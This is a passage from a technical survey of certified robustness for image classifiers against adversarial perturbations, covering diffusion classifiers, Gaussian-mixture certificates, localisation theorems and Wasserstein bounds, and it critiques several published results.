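The mean certified radius on the MNIST test set was 0.690 ± 0.005, compared with 0.48 for an earlier network with certificates. Schott and colleagues estimated the error from ten runs with different random seeds. The small spread shows that the search is consistent, but all ten runs could have missed the same minimum.

The median distance of the closest adversarial example the team found was 2.3. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap between the two figures is wide enough to leave the true robustness of ABS quite uncertain. The search in ABS also makes gradients hard to compute, so most of the attacks had to estimate them numerically or do without them. The team designed one attack specifically for ABS. This attack moves the image step by step towards a rival class's reconstruction. A stronger attack could still lower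 the 2.3 figure.

At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, ABS kept 80% accuracy under all the attacks combined, compared with 35% for a network trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples and 8% for an ordinary network. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, ABS kept 8% and the adversarially trained network kept 88%. An ℓ∞ perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 length of 8.4, far beyond the distances at which ABS usually fails. A version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white kept 77% at the same ℓ∞ radius.

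Schott and colleagues also report a median certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, but its published derivation contains a more serious error. The formula uses a perturbation that raises the predicted class's score, whereas the proof needs the one that lowers it most. The figure is therefore unreliable unless their program used a different formula.

ABS did not extend easily to more complex images. Its accuracy was only 54% in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, and its search requires more computation as the number of classes grows.

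### Attacks on other generative classifiers

Other classifiers built from variational autoencoders have done much worse under attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines one published in 2019. That classifier scored each class by combining four terms, which it computed for ten random codes per class. One term measured how well a decoder reproduced the image, another measured how well a second decoder reproduced the class label, and the other two measured how probable the code was.

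The random codes alone made the classifier mislabel an unchanged test image 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could fool it by submitting the same image repeatedly. The attackers then found that only the label term differed much between classes, so in practice a network that predicted labels determined the output, even though the classifier was generative in form. By targeting the label term alone, they reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255).

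The CIFAR-10 version modelled features, rather than pixels, that an ordinary image classifier had computed. The attackers changed each image until its features matched those of an image from another class. This always fooled both the classifier and a detector meant to reject suspicious inputs.

ABS works on pixels and has no label decoder, so it has neither of these weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* does not determine whether similar attacks would succeed against ABS.

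Small changes to an image can greatly alter the density a model assigns to it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) attacked models that compute an exact density by passing the image through an invertible network. Changing each colour value in one photograph of a frog by at most eight steps out of 255 raised its negative log-likelihood from 1.6 to 150, although the photograph still looked normal.

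They explain the effect with a single Gaussian. At its centre, the most damaging perturbation is in the direction where the data vary least. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, moving the input by 0.1 from the centre in that direction lowers the log-density by 50. ABS avoids such steep slopes because it assumes the same noise variance σ² in every direction. For some distributions, however, even a near-perfect density model can be fooled.

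### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models describe photographs far better than the autoencoders in ABS, and many can denoise an image on the assumption that it belongs to a given class. A diffusion classifier uses this ability to score each class y:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t to the image x.
2. Let the diffusion model denoise the result on the assumption that it shows class y.
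3. Compute the mean squared difference between the denoised image and x.
4. Multiply this error by a weight w_t and average over many noise levels t.

The method picks the class with the lowest average error. With suitable weights, the negative of the average error for class y equals the ELBO for that class, up to scaling and a constant. The method therefore approximates Bayes' rule, assuming all classes are equally frequent.

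The score approximates the class likelihoods less closely than this suggests. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares several sets of weights on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The weights that make the score a true ELBO, the theoretically justified choice for estimating likelihoods, gave an accuracy of 44.53%. The most accurate weights were those used to train the diffusion model, which emphasise other noise levels and gave 94.92%.

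*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) tested a diffusion classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Accuracy was 93.55% without an attack, 76.95% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 35.94% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Two earlier generative classifiers fell to 0% at both radii, and a third fell to 26.37% and 8.20%, respectively.

The paper also analyses an ideal diffusion model, which has the lowest possible denoising error on both the training and test images. A classifier made from it kept 100% accuracy under the same attacks. This is unsurprising, because the ideal model has in effect memorised every test image with its label, and an attacked image is still very close to its original. The paper nevertheless takes the result as evidence that accurate density estimation makes classification robust.

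Another defence in the same paper first moves each image by up to 8/255 per colour value to make it more likely under the diffusion model, and then classifies it. This raised accuracy at 8/255 to 75.67%, above the 70.90% of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. This figure is less certain than those for the plain classifier because the attack had to use approximate gradients. Computing exact ones through all five steps that move the image needed too much memory. With a single step, exact and approximate gradients gave almost the same accuracy.

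Later tests used larger models. In *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 kept 79.52% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks without any extra training. The improvement on the earlier 35.94% may come from the larger model, but it may also come from a weaker attack, because attacks are harder to run well on such a model. Diffusion classifiers have not replaced adversarial training. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), all the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by accuracy under attack, rely on adversarial training.

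### A Lipschitz bound for diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that no future attack could overturn. They assume that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that the program clips the denoised images to the same range. The mean squared error at each noise level is then also between 0 and 1. Averaging such a quantity over Gaussian noise limits how fast it can change with the input, much as in randomised smoothing, and the limit is proportional to 1/σ_t. For an image with D coordinates, they bound the Lipschitz constant of every class's score by

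L = average over t of (w_t/σ_t)(√(2/π) + 2/√D).

If the winning class leads by m, no perturbation shorter than m/(2L) can change the label.

The resulting radii are small. In a version of the theorem for class probabilities, the lead cannot exceed 1, which limits the radius to about 0.39. In practice, the average certified radius was only 0.0002 with the standard weights, because the lowest noise levels contribute most to the average of w_t/σ_t. If a classifier gave equal weight to the levels 0.01 and 1, dropping the lower one would make L about 100 times smaller.

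Weighting all noise levels equally gave an average certified radius of 0.009, and ignoring levels up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. But changing the weights changes the classifier, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the new one may actually be less robust because it uses only very noisy images.

The constants in the bound also need correcting. The term 2/√D arises because x is the target that the denoised image has to match. Noise does not smooth this dependence, so the term should not be divided by σ_t. The constant √(2/π) is twice as large as necessary for a quantity between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072), this excess more than compensates for the incorrect division at noise levels up to about 12, so the printed bound is valid there. At higher levels it can be too small.

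As with smoothing, a program has to estimate the scores from random samples, so the certificate has a small failure probability.

Chen and colleagues also searched the CIFAR-10 test set for the steepest slope, and the steepest they found was below 0.02. They take this as a sign that the true Lipschitz constant is much smaller than the proven bound. Like CLEVER's estimates, this measurement cannot certify robustness.

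### Classifying noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives larger radii because it uses the actual vote at each input instead of one worst-case slope. However, its base classifier has to label noisy copies of the input, and an ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean images. Chen and colleagues therefore derived an ELBO for images that contain noise with a known standard deviation σ_τ, and called the resulting method the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC).

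EPNDC adds more noise to the noisy copy x_τ to reach a higher level, and then estimates in two ways what the image looked like one level lower. One estimate uses x_τ itself and follows from the properties of Gaussian noise. The other uses the diffusion model's denoised image for class y. For example, suppose the noise levels are 0.5 for x_τ, 1.5 for the noisier image u, and 1 for the level in between. The estimates are then

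0.625·x_τ + 0.375·u and 0.556·h + 0.444·u,

where h is the denoised image for class y. A weighted sum of the squared differences over all higher levels gives the score, and the class with the smallest sum gets the vote.

A simpler version, the Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC), denoises x_τ once without assuming a class. It then adds more noise to x_τ, denoises the result for each class, and measures how far each reconstruction is from the one made without a class. Chen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to averaging EPNDC over many noisy copies, but it needs only one additional run of the network. As with EPNDC, the theoretically correct weights do not give the best accuracy, so Chen and colleagues use the training weights.

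EPNDC and APNDC both serve as base classifiers in a smoothing vote, so the smoothing theorem applies whether or not the ELBO is close to the true likelihood. The approximation that distinguishes APNDC from EPNDC does not weaken the certificate either.

The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy is for the classifier used at radius 0.25. The last column gives the number of noise levels at which each diffusion classifier computes its score.

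| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion | 88.0 | 73.8 | 41.6 | 31.0 | – |
| DensePure | 87.6 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 | – |
| EPNDC | 89.1 | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 | 100 |
| APNDC | 89.5 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 100 |
| APNDC | 91.2 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 | 1,000 |

At a radius of 0.5, APNDC with 1,000 levels certified 70.7%, compared with 64.6% for DensePure. With 512 images, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the leads at 0.25 and 0.5 are fairly convincing, but the lead at 1.0 is not. APNDC's diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, while the classifiers in the first two rows were trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

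Chen and colleagues also tried denoising each copy and then classifying it with an ordinary diffusion classifier. This gave a certified accuracy of 68.8% at radius 0.25 and 41.2% at radius 0.75, so the special treatment of noisy images helps.

### Sample sizes and cost

The comparison puts APNDC at a disadvantage because APNDC used 10,000 votes per image, while the other methods used 100,000. To certify a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.25, the lower bound on p_A must reach 0.99865. At α = 0.001, that allows at most 3 votes for other classes out of 10,000, but about 100 out of 100,000. More votes would probably have raised APNDC's certified accuracy at large radii.

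The reason for the small sample is the cost of each vote. A diffusion classifier needs a separate run of the network for every class and every noise level. With ten classes, 100 levels and 10,000 votes, certifying one image takes ten million runs, a quarter of DensePure's 40 million. The best results in the table, with 1,000 levels, take 100 million. (Chen and colleagues print totals ten times as high for both methods, which does not affect the comparison.)

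They found two ways to save computation. The first uses the same noisy image for every class at a given noise level. Only the differences between the classes' errors matter, and much of the random variation cancels when the noise is the same for every class. With this change, as few as eight noise levels were enough in a test of clean accuracy. The second discards unlikely classes after a few noise levels and compares only the remaining ones in detail. This can occasionally eliminate the right class, but the elimination is part of the base classifier, so the vote accounts for such mistakes.

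Discarding classes early is essential for ImageNet, which has 1,000 of them. Certifying one 64 × 64 pixel image with 1,000 votes would otherwise take about 35 days on one graphics card. Early elimination reduces this to about 28 hours, compared with three and a half days for DensePure with 10,000 votes. At that resolution, APNDC certified 38.3% of 512 images at a radius of 0.5 and 32.8% at 1.0. The best results from other methods were 31.5% and 18.6%, respectively. None of the methods used extra training data. Chen and colleagues ran the older methods themselves because nobody had published results at this image size.

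Despite these results, Chen and colleagues recommend the plain diffusion classifier in practice. They argue that only its certificate is weaker, and that it is probably more robust than the noised versions because it can use both clean and noisy images. The measurements don't show which is more robust. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, attacks show that the plain classifier's robust accuracy is at most 76.95%, and the certificates show that APNDC's is at least 70.7%, up to the small failure probability of smoothing.

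## Guarantees that depend on the data distribution

Most of the certificates so far concern a single input, and their proofs assume nothing about the distribution it came from. Other results concern the whole distribution. They describe when a robust classifier can exist, or bound the share of inputs that an attacker can exploit.

### Localisation

Several theorems published from 2018 onwards suggested that adversarial examples were unavoidable. One of them considers data on a sphere in n dimensions. It shows that an attack of length r can fool any classifier on all but a share

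αβ·exp(−(n − 1)r²/2)

of some class, where α is the highest value of that class's probability density and β depends only on n. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that if the density has a sharp enough peak, α is so large that the theorem excludes nothing. People recognise slightly altered photographs easily, so they suspected that real images have densities of this kind.

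Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small region. Suppose all data lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a classifier is wrong somewhere within distance r for at most a share η of inputs. Then at least one class has at least 1 − η of its probability in a region with volume at most C·exp(−nr), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. They later named this property localisation.

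For the proof, let A be the region that the classifier assigns to the class, and let S be the part of A that lies at least r from its boundary. S contains every input of the class that the classifier labels robustly. Expanding S by r in every direction keeps it inside A, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower bound on the volume this adds. The volume of S is therefore at most (1 − r)ⁿ times the volume of A, and (1 − r)ⁿ is less than exp(−nr).

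For CIFAR-10 images (n = 3,072) and r = 0.01, the factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even so, the condition allows widely spread classes, because a ball of radius 0.99 has just as small a share of the unit ball's volume. If C is close to the volume of the unit ball, a class spread evenly over the slightly smaller ball is localised. The condition is also weak when there are many classes. If K classes are equally frequent, each must be localised, but only for a share of 1 − Kη of its probability. With η = 5%, that share is half for ten classes and zero for twenty.

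Localisation alone is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Each class needs a region that contains at least 1 − η of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2r of the other classes' regions. Some classifier then has an error of at most η + γ under attacks of length r. The construction removes from each region every point within 2r of another region. The remaining points of different classes are more than 2r apart, so the balls of radius r around them do not overlap, and the classifier can give each ball the label of its class. The theorem sets no limit on the volume of the regions, so its guarantee relies on separation and does not require localisation.

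In one example, two classes fill thin strips that cross in the middle of a square with sides of length 2. If each strip is 0.02 wide and r = 0.05, the part of one strip that lies within 2r = 0.1 of the other is 0.22 long, or 11% of the strip's length. A classifier therefore exists that is robust on at least 89% of inputs.

These theorems do not provide a practical way to find the regions for real images. Pal and colleagues did build a classifier for data near a few flat, low-dimensional subspaces. It approximates each input as a combination of training images and takes a vote among their labels. The same training images determine the vote throughout a polyhedron around the input, so the label is constant there. The polyhedron can extend much further in some directions than any certified ball. On MNIST images scaled to length 1, attacks confined to these polyhedra reduced a smoothed network's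 accuracy to below 10% at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.4, but by construction they could not change the new classifier's predictions. Smoothing, however, covers some perturbations outside the polyhedron. The polyhedral certificate is valid even if the images are not near any subspace, but the vote is then more likely to be wrong.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) extends the theory to attackers who can change k of an image's n pixels by any amount. The necessary condition now limits the region's volume to at most C·exp(−k²/n), where C is at least 1. For ten pixels of an MNIST digit, the exponential is 0.88, so the condition barely restricts the region. The sufficient condition also holds for this and other distances, and it inspired a classifier called Box-NN. Box-NN represents the classes by boxes in pixel space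 and gives an input the label of the box for which the fewest of its pixels are out of range. Changing one pixel changes each of these counts by at most one, so if every box of another class has at least m more pixels out of range, changing fewer than m/2 pixels cannot alter the label. Pal and colleagues report that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Box-NN gives better certificates over a wide range of attack sizes than earlier methods, which vote over many subsets of pixels.

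### Upper limits from image generators

Localisation describes when robustness is possible, but not how robust a classifier can be on real images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimates this limit by treating the output of an image generator as the data distribution.

Suppose the generator turns a code z, drawn from a standard Gaussian, into an image of a given class, and that moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If a classifier mislabels a share e of the class, the codes of the mislabelled images form a set with probability e. An attacker who may move the image by r can move the code by at least r/L. Among all sets with probability e, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by a fixed distance. The attacker can therefore reach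 a mislabelled image from at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r/L)

of the codes. The half-space also appears in the proof for randomised smoothing, but there it limits the attacker's success, while here it guarantees some. With e = 5% and r = L, the share is 26%, so no classifier with this error rate can have a robust accuracy above 74%.

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to generated MNIST digits and to generated images of ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They compared the limits with the accuracy of trained networks under attack. All figures are percentages.

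| Generated images | ℓ2 radius | Estimated upper limit | Best network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| | 2 | 97.8 | 83.5 |
| | 3 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1 | 83.5 | 68.5 |
| | 2 | 81.8 | 49.1 |
| | 3 | 80.0 | 27.8 |

The limits apply to classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 1.5% on MNIST and 15% on ImageNet. Their values are consistent with the version of the theorem that requires this error in every class. A classifier with a lower error could exceed these limits.

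The limits are not proven, because Zhang and colleagues estimated L from random samples, which probably made it too small. A larger L would raise the limits and widen the gap between them and the trained networks. But these are upper limits, and there may be no classifier that comes close to them. Zhang and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce. Networks withstood this search much better than they withstood ordinary attacks, so most successful attacks seem to use images that the generator cannot produce. A better classifier might label those images correctly, but the search can also miss adversarial examples, so the achievable level of robustness remains uncertain.

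### A classifier for Gaussian mixtures

Pal and colleagues' theorems become easier to use if each class is a Gaussian, because its probability is concentrated in an ellipsoid around the mean. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use this to build a classifier called ELLIPS. If class i has mean μᵢ, covariance matrix Σᵢ and frequency πᵢ, its score is

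sᵢ(x) = −(x − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ.

This score equals twice the logarithm of πᵢp(x | i) plus a constant, so choosing the class with the highest score is the same as applying Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this method quadratic discriminant analysis. Unlike the ABS certificate, its certificate does not require a search for the nearest image of a rival class.

To derive the certificate, suppose class y wins at x, and consider its lead over a rival i. A perturbation δ changes this lead by exactly

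−2g·δ + δᵀWδ,

where g = Σ_y⁻¹(x − μ_y) − Σᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) and W = Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σ_y⁻¹. Let m be the margin at x and c the greatest length of g over all rivals. Let −λ be the lowest eigenvalue of any W, or let λ = 0 if no eigenvalue is negative. The margin after the perturbation is then at least

m − 2c‖δ‖₂ − λ‖δ‖₂².

Setting this to zero and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the certified radius:

r = m/(c + √(c² + λm)).

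Suppose two equally frequent classes lie on a line, with means 2 and −2 and variance 1. At x = 1, the squared distances to the means are 1 and 9, so m = 8. The two parts of g are −1 and 3, so c = 4. The variances are equal, so λ = 0 and r = 8/(4 + 4) = 1. This is the exact distance from x to the boundary at 0.

If the class at −2 has variance 4 instead, then m = 2.64, c = 1.75 and λ = 0.75, giving a radius of 0.66. This radius is again exact, because the boundary has moved to 0.34. Without the λ term, the formula would give 0.75, which is too large. With more classes or dimensions, the radius can be smaller than the true distance to the boundary, because the worst values of m, c and λ may belong to different rival classes or directions.

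On synthetic Gaussian mixtures, the certified accuracy of ELLIPS was close to its accuracy under attack. Its certificate does not require the data to be Gaussian, because the derivation uses only the scores. If the Gaussian fit is poor, the classifier mislabels more inputs, as with the generative classifiers in the previous section.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues also estimate how many samples are needed for the radius of a fitted classifier to approach that of the true mixture, but the number in their theorem is wrong. Their proof bounds the error by about (d/n)^(1/4) in d dimensions with n samples per class, so an error of ε needs about d/ε⁴ samples, but the theorem gives (d/ε)^(1/4). For d = 128 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof implies 1.3 million samples and the theorem implies 6. The mistake does not affect the certificate for the fitted classifier.

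### Adding a pretrained encoder

Pixels do not follow a simple Gaussian mixture, so the version for real images, GENELLIPS, applies ELLIPS to the output of an encoder. The encoder is based on FARE-4, a version of the image network CLIP further trained to resist attacks. Emmanouilidis and colleagues keep FARE-4 fixed and train a small network on top of it. The small network's 128 outputs should form a compact, roughly Gaussian cluster for each class.

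If the encoder stretches distances around x by at most a factor L, a perturbation of length r moves its output by at most Lr. Dividing the ELLIPS radius by L therefore gives a certified radius in pixel space, provided the bound on L holds throughout the ball of that radius around x. For example, an ELLIPS radius of 1 and L = 4 give a certified radius of 0.25. The printed theorem multiplies the square root by L but not the c beside it. In the example with m = 8 and c = 4, this would give a radius of 0.67 instead of 0.5 for L = 2. This looks like a misprint, since the proof multiplies both terms.

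On CIFAR-10, GENELLIPS had an ordinary accuracy of 90.1% and a reported certified accuracy of 84.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. The best earlier method in the comparison had 60.2% at 0.5, but the comparison left out methods that use diffusion models. On ImageNet, the reported certified accuracy of GENELLIPS was 45.7% at a radius of 1 and 31.1% at 2, compared with 67.0% and 42.2% for DensePure. GENELLIPS took 2.7 minutes per image, while ordinary smoothing took 3.0 and one-step diffusion denoising 25.6.

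These figures are not proofs, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L with CLEVER, which can underestimate it. If the true L were 1.5 times the estimate, a claimed radius of 0.5 would shrink to 0.33. The CIFAR-10 result at 0.5 is more than 20 points above the 55.8% that LipNeXt certified at a smaller radius of 0.42. Some of this lead may come from CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned photographs, and some from underestimates of L. A certificate would need a proven upper bound on L, which is hard to compute for such a large network.

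### The KL bound

Emmanouilidis and colleagues describe a different result as their main contribution. Let P be the true distribution of the encoder's outputs and Q the fitted Gaussian mixture. If the KL divergence from P to Q is KL, then

certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √(KL/2).

By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(KL/2). The proof applies this bound to the event that the method certifies the input.

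The bound is useful only if the fit is extremely good. A KL divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and at a divergence of 2 or more the bound guarantees nothing. Limiting the loss to one point requires a divergence of at most 0.0002, which is the divergence produced by shifting a Gaussian by just 0.02 standard deviations.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues use Mardia's normality test to support the assumption that the classes are Gaussian, instead of measuring the KL divergence. Every class in both datasets passed. But the test checks only skewness and the weight of the tails, and passing it does not put an upper limit on the divergence.

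A rough calculation suggests that the divergence is far too large. Suppose each CIFAR-10 class were a Gaussian in 128 dimensions. Its mean and covariance have 8,384 free parameters, and fitting p parameters to n samples typically leaves a divergence of about p/(2n). With 5,000 training images per class, the divergence is about 0.84, which allows a loss of 65 points. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so the divergence would be above 2.

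The proof also has a gap, because it counts all the inputs that the method certifies, whether or not it classifies them correctly. Shuffling the labels of the real images would leave P unchanged, but certified accuracy would fall to chance. The bound does hold if P and Q are joint distributions of outputs and labels. The bound also requires one value of L for all inputs, or at least a value that depends only on the encoder's output, because a point drawn from Q has no corresponding image around which to measure L.

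If L is valid, the certified radius for each image holds whatever the KL divergence is. Anyone can also measure certified accuracy directly on a labelled test set, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point for 10,000 images. The KL bound would matter only to someone who knew the certified accuracy on the fitted mixture but had no labelled test images.

### A nearly perfect model that attackers can fool

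A small KL divergence does not make a classifier robust. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, prove this with an example in which an attacker can fool a nearly perfect generative classifier on about half of all inputs. (Their formal statement guarantees only more than a third.)

There are two equally frequent classes in d dimensions:

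- Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell between distances 1 and 1 + Δ from the centre. A tiny share λ₁ is spread evenly over the ball of radius 1 inside the shell.
- Class 1 lies almost entirely between distances 2 and 3. An even smaller share λ₂ is spread evenly over the same inner ball.

The model's distribution for class 1 is exactly correct. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the ball of radius 1 + Δ. In high dimensions, nearly all of that ball's volume is in the outer shell, so this is almost correct too. But the model gives class 0 far too little probability in the inner ball, so it predicts class 1 there with high confidence. An attacker can move nearly any class 0 input inwards by about Δ to change the predicted label. The model also assigns the altered input a higher likelihood than the original, so rejecting unlikely inputs does not help.

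For instance, let d = 1,000, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁶ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁸. An input in the inner ball then has a 99% chance of belonging to class 0, but the model assigns class 1 a probability of almost 1. The KL divergence from the true joint distribution of inputs and labels to the model's is only 0.00004.

The bound of Emmanouilidis and colleagues limits the difference in certified accuracy between the two distributions to 0.45 points, but it does not ensure that certified accuracy is high under either. The classifier is just as fragile on inputs drawn from its own model. Nearly all of the model's class 0 is in the shell too, so certified accuracy at radius 0.1 cannot exceed about 50% under either distribution.

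A robust classifier exists for this data. The rule that labels every input within 1.5 of the centre as class 0 misclassifies only about one input in 200 million, even under attacks of length 0.1. The two classes are localised and well separated, as Pal and colleagues require, but a nearly perfect density model still leads to the wrong decision rule.

Fetaya and colleagues found related problems in image models that compute exact densities with an invertible network. Knowing which of ten labels is correct improves the log-likelihood by at most log 10, or about 2.3, while the log-likelihood of an image is in the thousands. Training for likelihood alone therefore does little to separate the classes, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 56.8%. Adding a classification loss and using a special design raised this to 84.0%.

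Fetaya and colleagues then attacked these classifiers together with a detector that rejects unlikely images. One attack, which starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original, always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ2 distance of 33/255, but never succeeded on MNIST within 1.5. The difference seems to come from how the model treats images that lie between classes. It accepted every blend of two CIFAR-10 images from different classes as a real image, whereas for MNIST it accepted the whole series of blends for only 0.5% of pairs. Placing MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds produced the same failure as on CIFAR-10, although accuracy was still 98%. They conclude that the main cause is variation in the images that is unrelated to the class.

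### Average-case certificates

A guarantee can also use the data distribution without modelling it. For example, the marginal guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues limits how often, on average, a quick test accepts an input whose label an attacker has changed.

The test adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and accepts if the score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the method first runs the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 tuning images. An attack within the radius cannot change the label of a certified image, so only uncertified images could lead to false acceptances. The method then picks the lowest threshold at which the test accepts few enough noisy copies of the uncertified images.

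The limit for the tuning images has to be stricter than the final limit α, because attacked inputs do not follow the same distribution as clean ones. The added noise makes it possible to bound this effect. If the test accepts uncertified clean images at a rate of at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

an attack of length r cannot raise the rate above α. For α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the stricter limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.41% at r = 0.5 and 0.083% at r = 0.75. The method also adds one imaginary failure to the count to allow for the next, unseen input. At r = 0.75, it would therefore need about 1,200 tuning images even if it saw no failures, which explains why the basic version has no results at that radius.

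The test falls further behind smoothing as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, the test accepted 29.0% of ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, while smoothing certified 54.7%. A version that takes 20,000 noisy copies of each tuning image bounds the effect of an attack separately for each image, which avoids the strict limit. With a larger network and a denoiser, this version accepted 38.9% of images at r = 0.75, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

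The test takes a single run, but finding the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the whole process needs 51 runs instead of 2,000. Users can also run the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an input. At r = 0.14, this raised the accepted share to 72.4%, slightly more than the 70.1% for smoothing alone, because the quick test may accept some images that smoothing cannot certify. This fallback reduced the average number of certification runs only from 1,950 to 779.

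The 5% limit is an average over possible tuning sets as well as over inputs. In one experiment at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.8%. If the source of the clean inputs changes, users have to retune the threshold on recent examples.

### Wasserstein certificates

The certificates above limit how far an attacker can move each input, whereas a Wasserstein certificate limits only the average movement. It bounds the expected loss under every distribution within a Wasserstein distance b of the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The attacker can therefore leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way.

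If the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, an attacker with budget b can raise its average by at most Lb. Another common method uses the average slope of the loss at the training inputs, but this is only an approximation for very small b and can underestimate the risk. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derives a bound that needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a slope. Let G(t) be the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause by moving any one training input by at most t. Chu proves that the average loss can rise by at most C(b), where C is the smallest concave function that is never below G. The bound holds however the attacker divides the budget between the inputs because C is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the inputs is at most C(b).

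Suppose a classifier labels every training input correctly, each input is at distance exactly 1 from the decision boundary, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This loss has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the boundary. G(t) is 0 for t < 1 and 1 for t ≥ 1, so C(b) = b up to b = 1. With b = 0.1, the bound on the error rate is 10%, which is exact because the attacker can move a tenth of the inputs across the boundary. An ordinary certificate at radius 0.1 would cover all of these inputs.

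The bound can be very loose when inputs differ, because G depends on the most vulnerable input. If one of 100 inputs is 0.1 from the boundary and the others are 1 away, an attacker with b = 0.1 can cause an error rate of about 11%, but the bound is 100%.

Chu also connects this framework to localisation. A classifier is robust on all but a share η of a finite dataset exactly when one can select at least a share 1 − η of the inputs such that the ball of radius r around each lies entirely in the region of the correct class. This condition is necessary and sufficient, unlike the conditions of Pal and colleagues, but it nearly restates the definition of robustness. It applies to one given classifier, and Chu notes that finding the right selection is NP-hard.

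Computing G exactly is usually impractical for a deep network, so Chu bounds it layer by layer with concave functions. These bounds can be tighter than those from Lipschitz constants when a layer's output levels off. For example, a sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4 allows its output to change by up to 1 when its input changes by 4, but the actual change is at most about 0.76.

A Wasserstein certificate could in principle cover new data as well as attacks, if b were at least the distance between the training set and the true distribution. But in n dimensions, this distance shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N training inputs, a drawback Chu acknowledges. For n = 3,072, increasing the training set from one image to 50,000 reduces N^(−1/n) by less than half a per cent.

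## Perturbations defined by a generative model

Most of the certificates so far cover a ball around the input, but many harmless changes to an image lie outside any useful ball. For example, if a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 40 pixels switch between black and white. The ℓ2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1, a radius at which the ball contains every possible image. Rotations, new lighting, snow and changes of pose can move an image just as far. A ball large enough to include them would also include images of other classes.

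Some of these changes have a formula. A rotation depends on one angle, so a verifier can bound each pixel over a range of angles. There is no such formula for snow, or for a face opening its eyes, but a generative model can learn these changes from examples. If G is the generator and z₀ is the code of the original image, the perturbation set can be

{G(z) : ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ δ}.

To certify a classifier f over this set, we treat f(G(z)) as one network whose input is z. The methods of the earlier sections then apply, but the generator adds many layers and was not trained to have tight bounds. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this is a problem even if the classifier itself is easy to certify.

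Interval and semidefinite bounds have been compared on a generator alone, the decoder of a variational autoencoder for MNIST with about 10,000 neurons. The aim was to prove that every latent code in a small box around an image's code produces an image close to the original. Interval bounds proved this for half of 100 test images when the box had a half-width of about 0.01 standard deviations of the encoder's distribution. Semidefinite bounds did so for half of the images at a half-width of about 0.5 standard deviations.

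### Following a line of codes

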